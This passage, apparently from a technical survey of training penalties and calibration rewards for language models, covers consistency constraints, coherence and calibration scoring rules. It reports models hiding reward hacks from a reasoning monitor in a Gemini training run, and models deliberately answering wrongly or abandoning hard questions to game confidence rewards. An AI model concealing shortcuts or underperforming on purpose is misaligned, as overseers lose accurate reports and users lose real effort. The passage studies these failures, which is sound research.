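$$\max_\pi\ L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi]=0.$$

Because $\phi$ is never positive, this permits no clashes. Pres and colleagues consider such conditions unsuited to ordinary gradient training. They suggest enforcing them when the model is in use by discarding answers that clash, which would leave the model's weights unchanged. At an agreement rate of 42%, a system would generate about 2.4 pairs for each one it kept.

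A weighted penalty is easier to train on:

$$\max_\pi\ L(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi].$$

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can treat $\phi$ as part of the reward, but the penalty acts on both answers. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of replying 6 to the student who suggests 6 and to the one who suggests 5. The agreement rate is $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$, and its derivatives are $2b-1$ with respect to $a$ and $2a-1$ with respect to $b$. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, these are −0.2 and +0.8. The penalty therefore mostly pushes the model towards 6 for the second student, but also pushes it towards the wrong answer for the first. A developer can avoid this by holding one answer fixed during an update and training only the other.

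*Posterior regularisation*, which Ganchev and colleagues introduced in 2010 for models with hidden variables, works through an intermediate target. Let $Q$ be the set of all distributions over groups of answers that satisfy the constraint. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \left[L(\pi)-\min_{q\in Q} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)\right].$$

(Pres and colleagues print a plus sign before the divergence, but a cost needs a minus in an objective to be maximised.) Training finds the consistent distribution nearest to the current model and then moves the model towards it. For a score of 0 or −1, the nearest one is easy to find. Let $C$ be the set of groups that fit. Any $q$ confined to $C$ satisfies

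$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,C)\big)-\log\pi(C),$$

and the first term on the right vanishes when $q$ is the model's own distribution with the clashes removed and the rest scaled up. The cost is therefore $-\log\pi(C)$, where $\pi(C)$ is the agreement rate. Its slope is one over that rate, about 2.4 at 42% agreement and 100 at 1%. Posterior regularisation thus pulls hardest when consistent answers are rare, whereas the slope of the weighted penalty is $\lambda$ at every rate.

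Many methods approximate this by *filtering*. They sample groups of answers, drop the groups whose answers clash, and fine-tune the model on the rest. In the example, both answers are 6 with probability 0.36 and both are 5 with probability 0.06, so 86% of the remaining pairs say 6. If the model learned these proportions exactly for each prompt, a second round would raise the figure to 97%.

However, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the model had replied 6 to the second student only 5% of the time, 6 would make up 32% of the surviving pairs after one round and 18% after two. Repeated filtering would then produce a model that consistently replies 5.

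*Relabelling* changes the training targets instead of discarding them. For example, a program can generate "12 − 18 = −6" from "18 − 12 = 6" by swapping the numbers and flipping the sign of the result. Researchers have used the same method to counter gender bias by swapping gendered words in the training text. The target can also be a pseudo-label, such as the model's own answer when the prompt doesn't suggest one. Relabelling determines in advance which answer the model should keep, so any error in that answer spreads to every version of the prompt.

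### When a penalty is equivalent to a strict condition

Developers often set a penalty weight when they actually want a certain level of behaviour, say at least 80% agreement. Requiring that level directly means minimising $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)\le\varepsilon$, while using a penalty means minimising $f(x)+c\,g(x)$ for a fixed weight $c$. If $f$ and $g$ are *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph, then under mild conditions there is a value of $c$, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, for which the solution to the strict problem also solves the penalised one.

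The KL penalty is an example. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers and the KL divergence is convex, so the problem is convex as long as we choose those probabilities directly. For the model that began by calculating 10% of the time and copying 30%, the exact solution diverges from the reference by 0.12 at $\beta=1$ and by 0.86 at $\beta=0.2$. A developer who replaced the penalty with a cap of 0.12 on the divergence would get the same policy as with $\beta=1$. The multiplier $\beta$ is also the rate at which the expected reward rises with the cap. Raising the cap by 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the expected reward when the cap is 0.12, and about 0.002 when it is 0.86.

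Even in a convex problem, a weight may fail to pick out the level the developer wants. Suppose the model always replies 6 to the student who suggests 6, and a flawed grader pays 1 for agreeing with the student who suggests 5 and 0 for correcting them. If the model corrects that student with probability $b$, the reward from that prompt is $1-b$ and the two answers agree with probability $b$. The penalised objective is

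$$(1-b)-\lambda(1-b)=(1-\lambda)(1-b).$$

The best choice is never to correct the student when $\lambda$ is below 1, and always to correct the student when it is above 1. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every value of $b$ is equally good, so no weight makes 80% agreement better than every alternative.

Without convexity, there may be no penalty weight that gives the constrained solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0° and 90°, subject to $\sin x\le\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the solution is 30°. But the penalised objective $\cos x+c\sin x$ is concave on this range, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. Below $c=1$ the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the constraint. Above $c=1$ it is at 0°, where $\sin x$ is far below the limit and $\cos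 x$ is higher than at 30°. Setting $c$ to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, therefore gives 90° rather than 30°.

Neural networks are not convex in their weights. Agreement between two sampled answers is also not convex in the answer probabilities, because it multiplies one probability by another. A fixed penalty weight may still work well on a given problem, but there is no general guarantee.

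It can also be expensive to find. When Ramirez and colleagues required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, a search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. They contrast this with constrained methods, which can solve the same problem in a single run by adjusting the weight as training proceeds. For a required agreement rate $\kappa$ and a measured rate $c$, the simplest rule is

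$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\kappa-c)\big).$$

With $\kappa=0.8$, $c=0.42$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.19. The weight falls once agreement exceeds 80%. A fixed penalty is the same procedure with $\eta=0$. The adjustment can overshoot. In the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer only with a damped version of the rule, which responds to both the current and the accumulated violation.

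Researchers had already used this approach in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where the reward comes from models that predict people's preferences. Moskovitz and colleagues studied combinations of several such reward models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They found that raising a reward model's score improved actual output quality only up to a point, after which quality fell. They used Lagrange multipliers to keep training within these limits, which improved the final evaluation. The limits depended on the correlation between the reward models, so a developer could not safely set each one separately.

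Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability. Anyone can check whether a model meets a stated level of 80%, and lowering that level is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

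The earlier argument for mild penalties applies when a developer only suspects that the right policy will be consistent. If consistency is itself a requirement, as when a lending model must not change its decision with the applicant's ethnicity, there is nothing to trade off, and it makes more sense to specify the level of consistency required.

### Priors on weights and priors on behaviour

The most familiar kind of regularisation in neural networks is *weight decay*, which adds a cost for large weights. It has a Bayesian interpretation. If we expect the weights $\theta$ to follow a bell curve around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable weights given the data maximise

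$$\log p(\text{data}\,|\,\theta)-\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A consistency penalty adds another term, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, which amounts to multiplying the prior probability of each setting of the weights by $e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}[\phi]}$. With $\lambda=5$, this factor is 0.055 for the policy that scored −0.58 and 1 for a policy that never contradicts itself. This interpretation is exact only if the main objective is a log-likelihood. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to serve as the evidence, as it does in the Bayesian account of the KL penalty.

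The weight decay prior concerns a network's weights, while the consistency prior concerns its outputs. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. The consistency score therefore stays the same, but the weight decay penalty can change greatly. A network with small weights can also copy students' answers as easily as it can calculate, so weight decay has no particular tendency to remove copying. A consistency penalty can target copying directly, but only on the kinds of prompts that the developer thought to compare.

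A KL penalty is also a prior on behaviour, but it preserves the reference model's habits, including copying. A consistency penalty compares the policy only with itself, so it does not preserve a habit just because the reference model has it.

### Coherence as description length

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, make the link to regularisation more precise for one kind of consistency. They consider a complete set of answers, one for each prompt, and measure how predictable the answers are from one another according to a prior model, usually a pretrained language model. The *coherence* of the set is

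$$\chi=\sum_{n}\log_2 P\big(y_n\,|\,x_n,\ (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big).$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the prior model assigns to all the answers together. By a standard result in data compression, $-\chi$, rounded up, is the number of bits needed to encode the answers with a code built from that model. Maximising coherence is therefore the same as minimising description length.

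In one of their examples, a prior model gives probability 0.3 to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, at 1.74 bits compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Picking the most likely answer to each question separately would miss this pair, because for burgers alone mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.3.

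Short descriptions help because there are few of them. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a set of answers' accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen labelled prompts differs from its accuracy on all prompts by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This plays the same role as the bound with $\ln(1/P(h))$, but the weight $P(h)$ now comes from a language model. For 1,000 labels and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is at most 15 percentage points for answers that take 20 bits to describe. For answers that take 200 bits, the limit rises to 45 points, which is of little use.

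Their main theorem is that, among all regularisers based on description length, the one whose prior is closest in KL divergence to the source of the true answers maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A pretrained model is the natural candidate for this prior because it has learned from so much text.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The probability of a set of answers must not depend on the order in which the model reads them, which is only roughly true of real language models. The permitted risk of failure, $\delta$, must also be so small that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than the description length of the answers. For a set of answers with a 200-bit description, $\log_2(1/\delta)$ might be 2,000. But the bound subtracts $\sqrt{2\log_2(1/\delta)/N}$ from the accuracy it guarantees, where $N$ is the number of labels, and with fewer than 4,000 labels this term would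 exceed 100 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues stress that the method with the best lower bound is not necessarily the best method, and they did not compare coherence with other regularisers experimentally.

The proof also assumes that training uses correct labels alongside coherence. They conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same result, with the labels' influence coming only through the prior model, and support this with a heuristic argument. The conjecture, not the proof, applies to methods without labels, such as internal coherence maximisation, which searches for answers that predict one another.

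In small experiments, Qiu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, an open model, repeatedly answer 100 school mathematics questions. The prompt for each question included the model's own answers to other questions, and its weights did not change. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and accuracy on separate test questions rose from roughly 30% to 40%. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but inaccurate. Drawing half of the samples from the original prompt reduced this problem, much as a KL penalty would.

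### Penalising the description instead of the behaviour

A model can meet a constraint without making the improvement the constraint was meant to produce. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

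Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that wording related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by its wording would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

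This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google also did a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, and the wording stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks, but weaker evidence about why hacking increased.

The same thing could happen with any constraint that compares a model's behaviour with its description of that behaviour. If training can change both, it may change whichever is easier, and rewording an explanation is often easier than solving a problem properly. Applying the penalty only to the finished solution, not to the reasoning, would at least remove the direct incentive to hide shortcuts. Replacing the fixed penalty with a strict condition would not have helped, because its adjustable weight would have kept rising until the suspicious wording fell to the required level.

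## Rewards for calibrated confidence and how they can be gamed

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a confident guess scores higher on average than "I don't know", as the arithmetic example showed. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) links this incentive to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

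One remedy is to charge for errors. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, start from a quiz of this kind that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

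$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. At $t=0.75$ an error costs 3 points, so a model with an 80% chance gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one with a 30% chance loses 1.8. Setting $t=0$ brings back the original reward and the incentive to guess.

A reward with a single abstention threshold teaches a model only to judge whether its chance of being correct is above that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above 50%. They then asked the model for numerical confidence and measured the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The ECE was 0.31, only slightly better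 than the 0.37 of ordinary RLVR. They also point out that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, which would keep it from improving at them.

### Scoring a stated probability

The alternative is to ask for a number and score it. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The two most common proper scoring rules are

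$$\text{Brier score}=(q-a)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q).$$

Both are penalties, so lower is better. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and the first is zero only at $q=p$. For log loss, the derivative of the average penalty with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/\big(q(1-q)\big)$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the minimum is again at $q=p$.

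Some natural-looking scores fail this test. The plain distance $|q-a|$ averages $p+q(1-2p)$. With a 70% chance of being right, that is $0.7-0.4q$, which is smallest when the model reports 100%, so training on this score would teach a model to exaggerate.

The two proper rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. At 99.99% confidence, the penalties are 1.0 and 9.2. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit.

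In practice, the probability $p$ is the share of correct answers among the cases that the model can't tell apart. Each answer to a sum is either right or wrong once the model has written it, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which it is.

### Adding a reward for being right

If the reward scores only confidence, a model can settle on the degenerate solution of answering everything wrongly with 0% confidence. This happened when Damani and colleagues took a model that RLVR had already made accurate and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%.

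Their main proposal, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), instead pays for correctness and calibration together:

$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

A correct answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, a wrong one at 80% earns −0.64, and a wrong one at 0% earns 0. Using the formula for the average Brier score, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Both parts of their theorem follow from this line. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$, the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer gets 0. In their experiments, models trained with RLCR were about as accurate on the trained task as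 those trained with RLVR, and their confidence was far better calibrated.

The square changes how much the average reward rises as the model improves. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward under plain RLVR but only 0.0075 under RLCR. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 under RLVR and 0.0925 under RLCR. Progress on hard questions never lowers the average reward under RLCR, but it raises it only slightly.

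### When a wrong answer pays best

Suppose a developer cares more about calibration and gives the Brier score a weight of $k$. Honest effort now earns

$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If it tries to answer correctly and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 with $k=1$ and 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 with $k=2$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in both cases, so the model does better by answering wrongly when $k=2$. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. It happens even though the checker makes no mistake and the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

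Giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying when $p$ is below $1-1/k$, which is 50% for a weight of $k=2$. With log loss at a weight of 1, the threshold is about 65%.

A model can raise its reward by giving up on only some questions. With $k=2$ and a 20% chance of success, honest effort gets an average reward of −0.12. If the model tries on only half of such questions, writes gibberish on the rest and states 10% confidence throughout, it is still calibrated and its average reward rises to −0.08. Tan and colleagues use this kind of mixed strategy to explain why the reward for honest effort must always increase with the chance of being right, $p$. With $k=2$, it falls until $p$ reaches 25% and rises after that. A model with a 30% chance of success can therefore increase its reward either by improving slightly or by abandoning the question. Which behavior training reinforces may depend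 on whether the model ever happens to write "I don't know" with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues built a small task to test the problem with log loss. Each example had five options with unknown probabilities. The model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one, but it could also answer −1, which was always wrong. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such examples. The copy trained with the RLCR reward predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The copy trained with log loss in place of the Brier score answered −1 with zero confidence on nearly every example, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

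The same substitution did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several short texts. Accuracy was 59.5% with log loss and 62.1% with the Brier score, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of hacking. A model trained with a flawed reward therefore doesn't always learn to exploit it.

### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards avoid the incentive. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a correct answer at confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The average reward is $E(q,p)=p\,f(q)+(1-p)\,g(q)$. They call a scheme *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

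1. *Interpretability*: $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
2. *Proper scoring*: for every $p$, the average reward $E(q,p)$ is highest at $q=p$.
3. *Best effort*: the honest reward $E(p,p)$ rises with $p$.

A weak version of the definition allows ties. The plain right-or-wrong reward meets only the weak version, because it doesn't depend on confidence. Interpretability is redundant, since proper scoring implies it.

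Their main theorem replaces these conditions with ones that are easier to check. For smooth $f$ and $g$, a scheme is weakly non-hackable over all confidences between 0 and 1 if and only if there is a function $h$ such that

$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1}=\frac{g'(q)}{q}=h(q),\qquad h(q)\le 0,\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+),$$

where $0^+$ means the limit as confidence approaches zero. If $h$ is negative everywhere, the scheme is non-hackable in the strict sense. In words, a small rise in confidence must add to the reward for a right answer and subtract from the reward for a wrong one in the ratio $(1-q):q$. At 80% confidence, for example, each extra point for being right must come with four points lost for being wrong. And at the lowest confidence, a right answer must still earn at least as much as a wrong one.

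The proof rests on two derivatives. The first condition gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial q}=p\,f'(q)+(1-p)\,g'(q)=(q-p)\,h(q),$$

which is positive (or zero) below $p$ and negative (or zero) above it, so honesty is optimal. The honest reward $E(p,p)$ changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, because the effects of adjusting the confidence cancel out. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, the gap between them is narrowest at zero confidence, and a developer only has to check it there.

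For correctness plus a Brier score of weight $k$, $h$ equals $-2k$ and the gap at zero is $1-k$. The scheme is therefore safe up to a weight of 1, which is the weight RLCR uses. With log loss, the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no positive weight is safe unless the developer forbids extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues converted whole numbers from 0 to 100 into confidences no lower than 1/202, which makes log loss safe up to a weight of about 0.19.

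They also connect their schemes to the quiz with a penalty for errors. Imagine the model taking that quiz at every threshold $t$ at once, each with a weight $w(t)$, and read a stated confidence of $q$ as an instruction to answer wherever the threshold is below $q$. The total rewards are

$$f(q)=\int_0^q w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(q)=-\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Every weakly non-hackable scheme has this form, apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$. With $w(t)=2(1-t)$, the integrals are $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which is the RLCR reward. With $w(t)=1$, they are $f(q)=q$ and $g(q)=q+\ln(1-q)$. Tan and colleagues call this scheme the Brier-log hybrid because it behaves like half the RLCR reward at low confidence and like log loss at high confidence.

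### What small models did

Tan and colleagues trained three small open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, with each reward. The data included two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and a version of HotpotQA with two of the ten texts removed for each question. The removed texts were irrelevant to easy questions. Medium questions were missing one of the two texts needed to answer them, and hard questions were missing both, so the model had to rely on memory. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training on each set.

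| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| RLCR (Brier, weight 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
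| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

Log loss without a correctness reward also left accuracy near zero everywhere. With a correctness reward and a Brier weight of 2, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on the hard ones. The theory predicts this selective loss, which could be hard to spot in practice. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might even rise during training while the model stops attempting its hardest questions. On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. Models that stopped attempting questions wrote answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

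On the hardest third of BigMath, a weight of 2 should have made giving up the better strategy for most questions, but accuracy hardly changed. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when hacking appears.

Most of the safe schemes stayed within about two percentage points of the right-or-wrong reward. The clearest exception was the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath, which lost 20 points on easy problems, 17 on medium ones and 13 on hard ones. The theorem guarantees that honest, calibrated effort is the best strategy, but a model in early training is often far from calibrated. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 3B got 25% of BigMath questions right while stating about 95% confidence on average. Its average RLCR reward would have been −0.43. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence would have scored better, and answering properly with more modest confidence would have scored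 better still. A wrong answer at 95% confidence gets −2.05 under the hybrid, compared with −0.90 under RLCR. This harsher penalty might explain the collapse on DeepMath, but that is only a guess.

RLCR also produced less accurate models than RLVR in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), which trained several models on BigMath and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.9% after RLVR and 54.8% after RLCR. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5% and 52.1%, respectively. A reward that never favours a wrong answer can therefore still produce a less accurate model. One reason may be that RLCR gives little reward for progress on hard questions.

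### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

All strictly non-hackable schemes have the same ideal confidence, but they differ in how much they penalize deviations from it. RLCR's penalty is $(q-p)^2$, which treats overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues constructed two families of schemes, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, that penalize one direction less than the other, and placed them on a range from the right-or-wrong reward to the Brier-log hybrid. The table shows each scheme's penalty when a model with a 70% chance of being right claims 90% or 50% confidence. The last column gives Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy minus its average confidence after training on BigMath, so a negative number means overconfidence.

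| Scheme | Cost of claiming 90% | Cost of claiming 50% | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | −0.04 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | −0.02 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | +0.04 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | −0.01 |

The trend is in the expected direction, though not perfectly regular, and was similar for the other models and datasets, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in an invalid format. Most of the improvement comes from scoring confidence at all, and the choice among the safe schemes matters less. A lean is useful mainly when a model can't learn to judge its chances exactly and one kind of error is worse than the other.

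*RL-ARC* appears to introduce a lean by another route. Lee and Lee have the model state a second confidence $r$, in its reasoning, and subtract a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and a multiple of $r^2$ when it is wrong. If both multiples are 1, the best value of $r$ is $pq$, and the best stated confidence in the answer is

$$q=\frac{p}{1+p(1-p)}.$$

A model with a 50% chance of being correct maximises its expected reward by stating 40% confidence, so the reward is no longer proper and favours understatement. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower ECE on the mathematics benchmarks than under RLCR (0.18 against 0.22), and its accuracy of 56.5% was close to that of RLVR. Lee and Lee attribute this to the model's attention to the quality of its reasoning. Another possibility is that the bias towards understatement offset some of the remaining overconfidence.

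### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Even a proper reward can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO makes models severely overconfident when they predict events that depend on chance, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, half the predictions sampled in a group are 70% and half are 80%, and the reward is minus the log loss. If the event happens, the predictions of 80% earn 0.13 more than the others, and if it doesn't, they earn 0.41 less. On average they earn 0.03 less, so training should favour 70%. But dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages in a group with two equally common rewards into +1 and −1, however far apart the rewards were. The predictions of 80% then get +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%,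 an average of +0.4, so the update makes them more likely. The same arithmetic would then favour 90% over 80%.

Real groups contain a wider mix of predictions, but the bias remains. Once most predictions are above 50%, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. The division therefore shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gains, and the effect grows as predictions become more extreme.

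Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data, with 20 categories of question that each had its own probability of a "yes". Under GRPO, a minimal model learned to predict 1% for every category with a probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division by the group's standard deviation. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in cells. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. PPO, which doesn't use this division, also gave well-calibrated predictions on both tasks.

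All the algorithms were about equally accurate when a prediction above 50% counted as a "yes", so accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Exaggerating a probability doesn't move it across 50%, but it does lose information about which cases are more likely. In the artificial data, a random "yes" case ranked above a random "no" case 75% of the time under GRPO (counting ties as half) and 82% of the time without the division.

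Bereket and Leskovec trained only with log loss, but their calculations for the Brier score show a similar bias. The mechanism is clearest when every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome, as with a gene experiment. In mathematics, some of a group's answers may be right and others wrong, so the effect could differ. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left the division out of their training, so their results may not carry over to standard GRPO.

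## What calibration training changes beyond stated confidence

A model can raise its calibration reward by giving better answers, or by giving the same answers with more accurate confidence estimates. In experiments on open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, the confidence estimates consistently improve, but the evidence that the answers also improve is much weaker.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

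Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, in a single pass over 20,000 HotpotQA questions with 32 sampled answers each. A third of the questions came with both texts needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither. After answering, the model had to write an analysis of what might be wrong and then state its confidence. They trained a second copy with plain RLVR to only reason and answer, and asked it for its confidence during testing.

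On HotpotQA questions with both texts present, accuracy was 62.1% after RLCR and 63.0% after RLVR, and the ECE was 0.03 and 0.37 respectively. A model can have a low ECE without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it was right 62% of the time and always reported 62%, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score about 0.24. The Brier scores were 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for RLVR, so most of the improvement could have come from lowering every confidence.

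AUROC is a better test of insight. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It was 0.50 for RLVR, which is chance level, and 0.69 for RLCR. On questions with the same mix of missing texts as in training, RLCR's score rose to 0.80, perhaps because a missing text is an obvious reason for doubt. The model had therefore learned something from RLCR about which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

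Much of this carried over to six other datasets, which covered trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two kinds of mathematics. The average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR. But RLCR did worse than RLVR on CommonsenseQA, where all the models were right about 90% of the time. RLVR's usual near-certainty was roughly justified there, and its ECE was 0.09. RLCR's ECE was 0.30, which at that accuracy means it was badly underconfident.

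Average accuracy on the six datasets was 56.2% after RLCR, 53.9% after RLVR and 53.3% for the base model. Nearly all of the gap between the two trained models comes from the two mathematics datasets. RLCR scored 86.3% against RLVR's 80.1% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 45.4% against 38.6% on the harder MATH-500. On the other four datasets, RLCR averaged 51.4% and RLVR 51.2%. The base model scored 46.8% on MATH-500, so both methods reduced accuracy there, RLCR by much less.

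The 95% confidence intervals for the two models overlap on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K. These intervals account only for variation from the sampling of test questions. Accuracy can also vary between training runs that use the same reward, and Damani and colleagues do not report repeated runs to measure this variation.

Other models and training data provide a rough check. The table compares average results on tasks outside the training data. Damani and colleagues ran the first four comparisons, and Lee and Lee ran the last three while testing their method, RL-ARC. The test sets differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

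| Model and training data | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 47.8% | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.8% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BigMath | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BigMath | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
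| Qwen3-8B, BigMath | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B (distilled), BigMath | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

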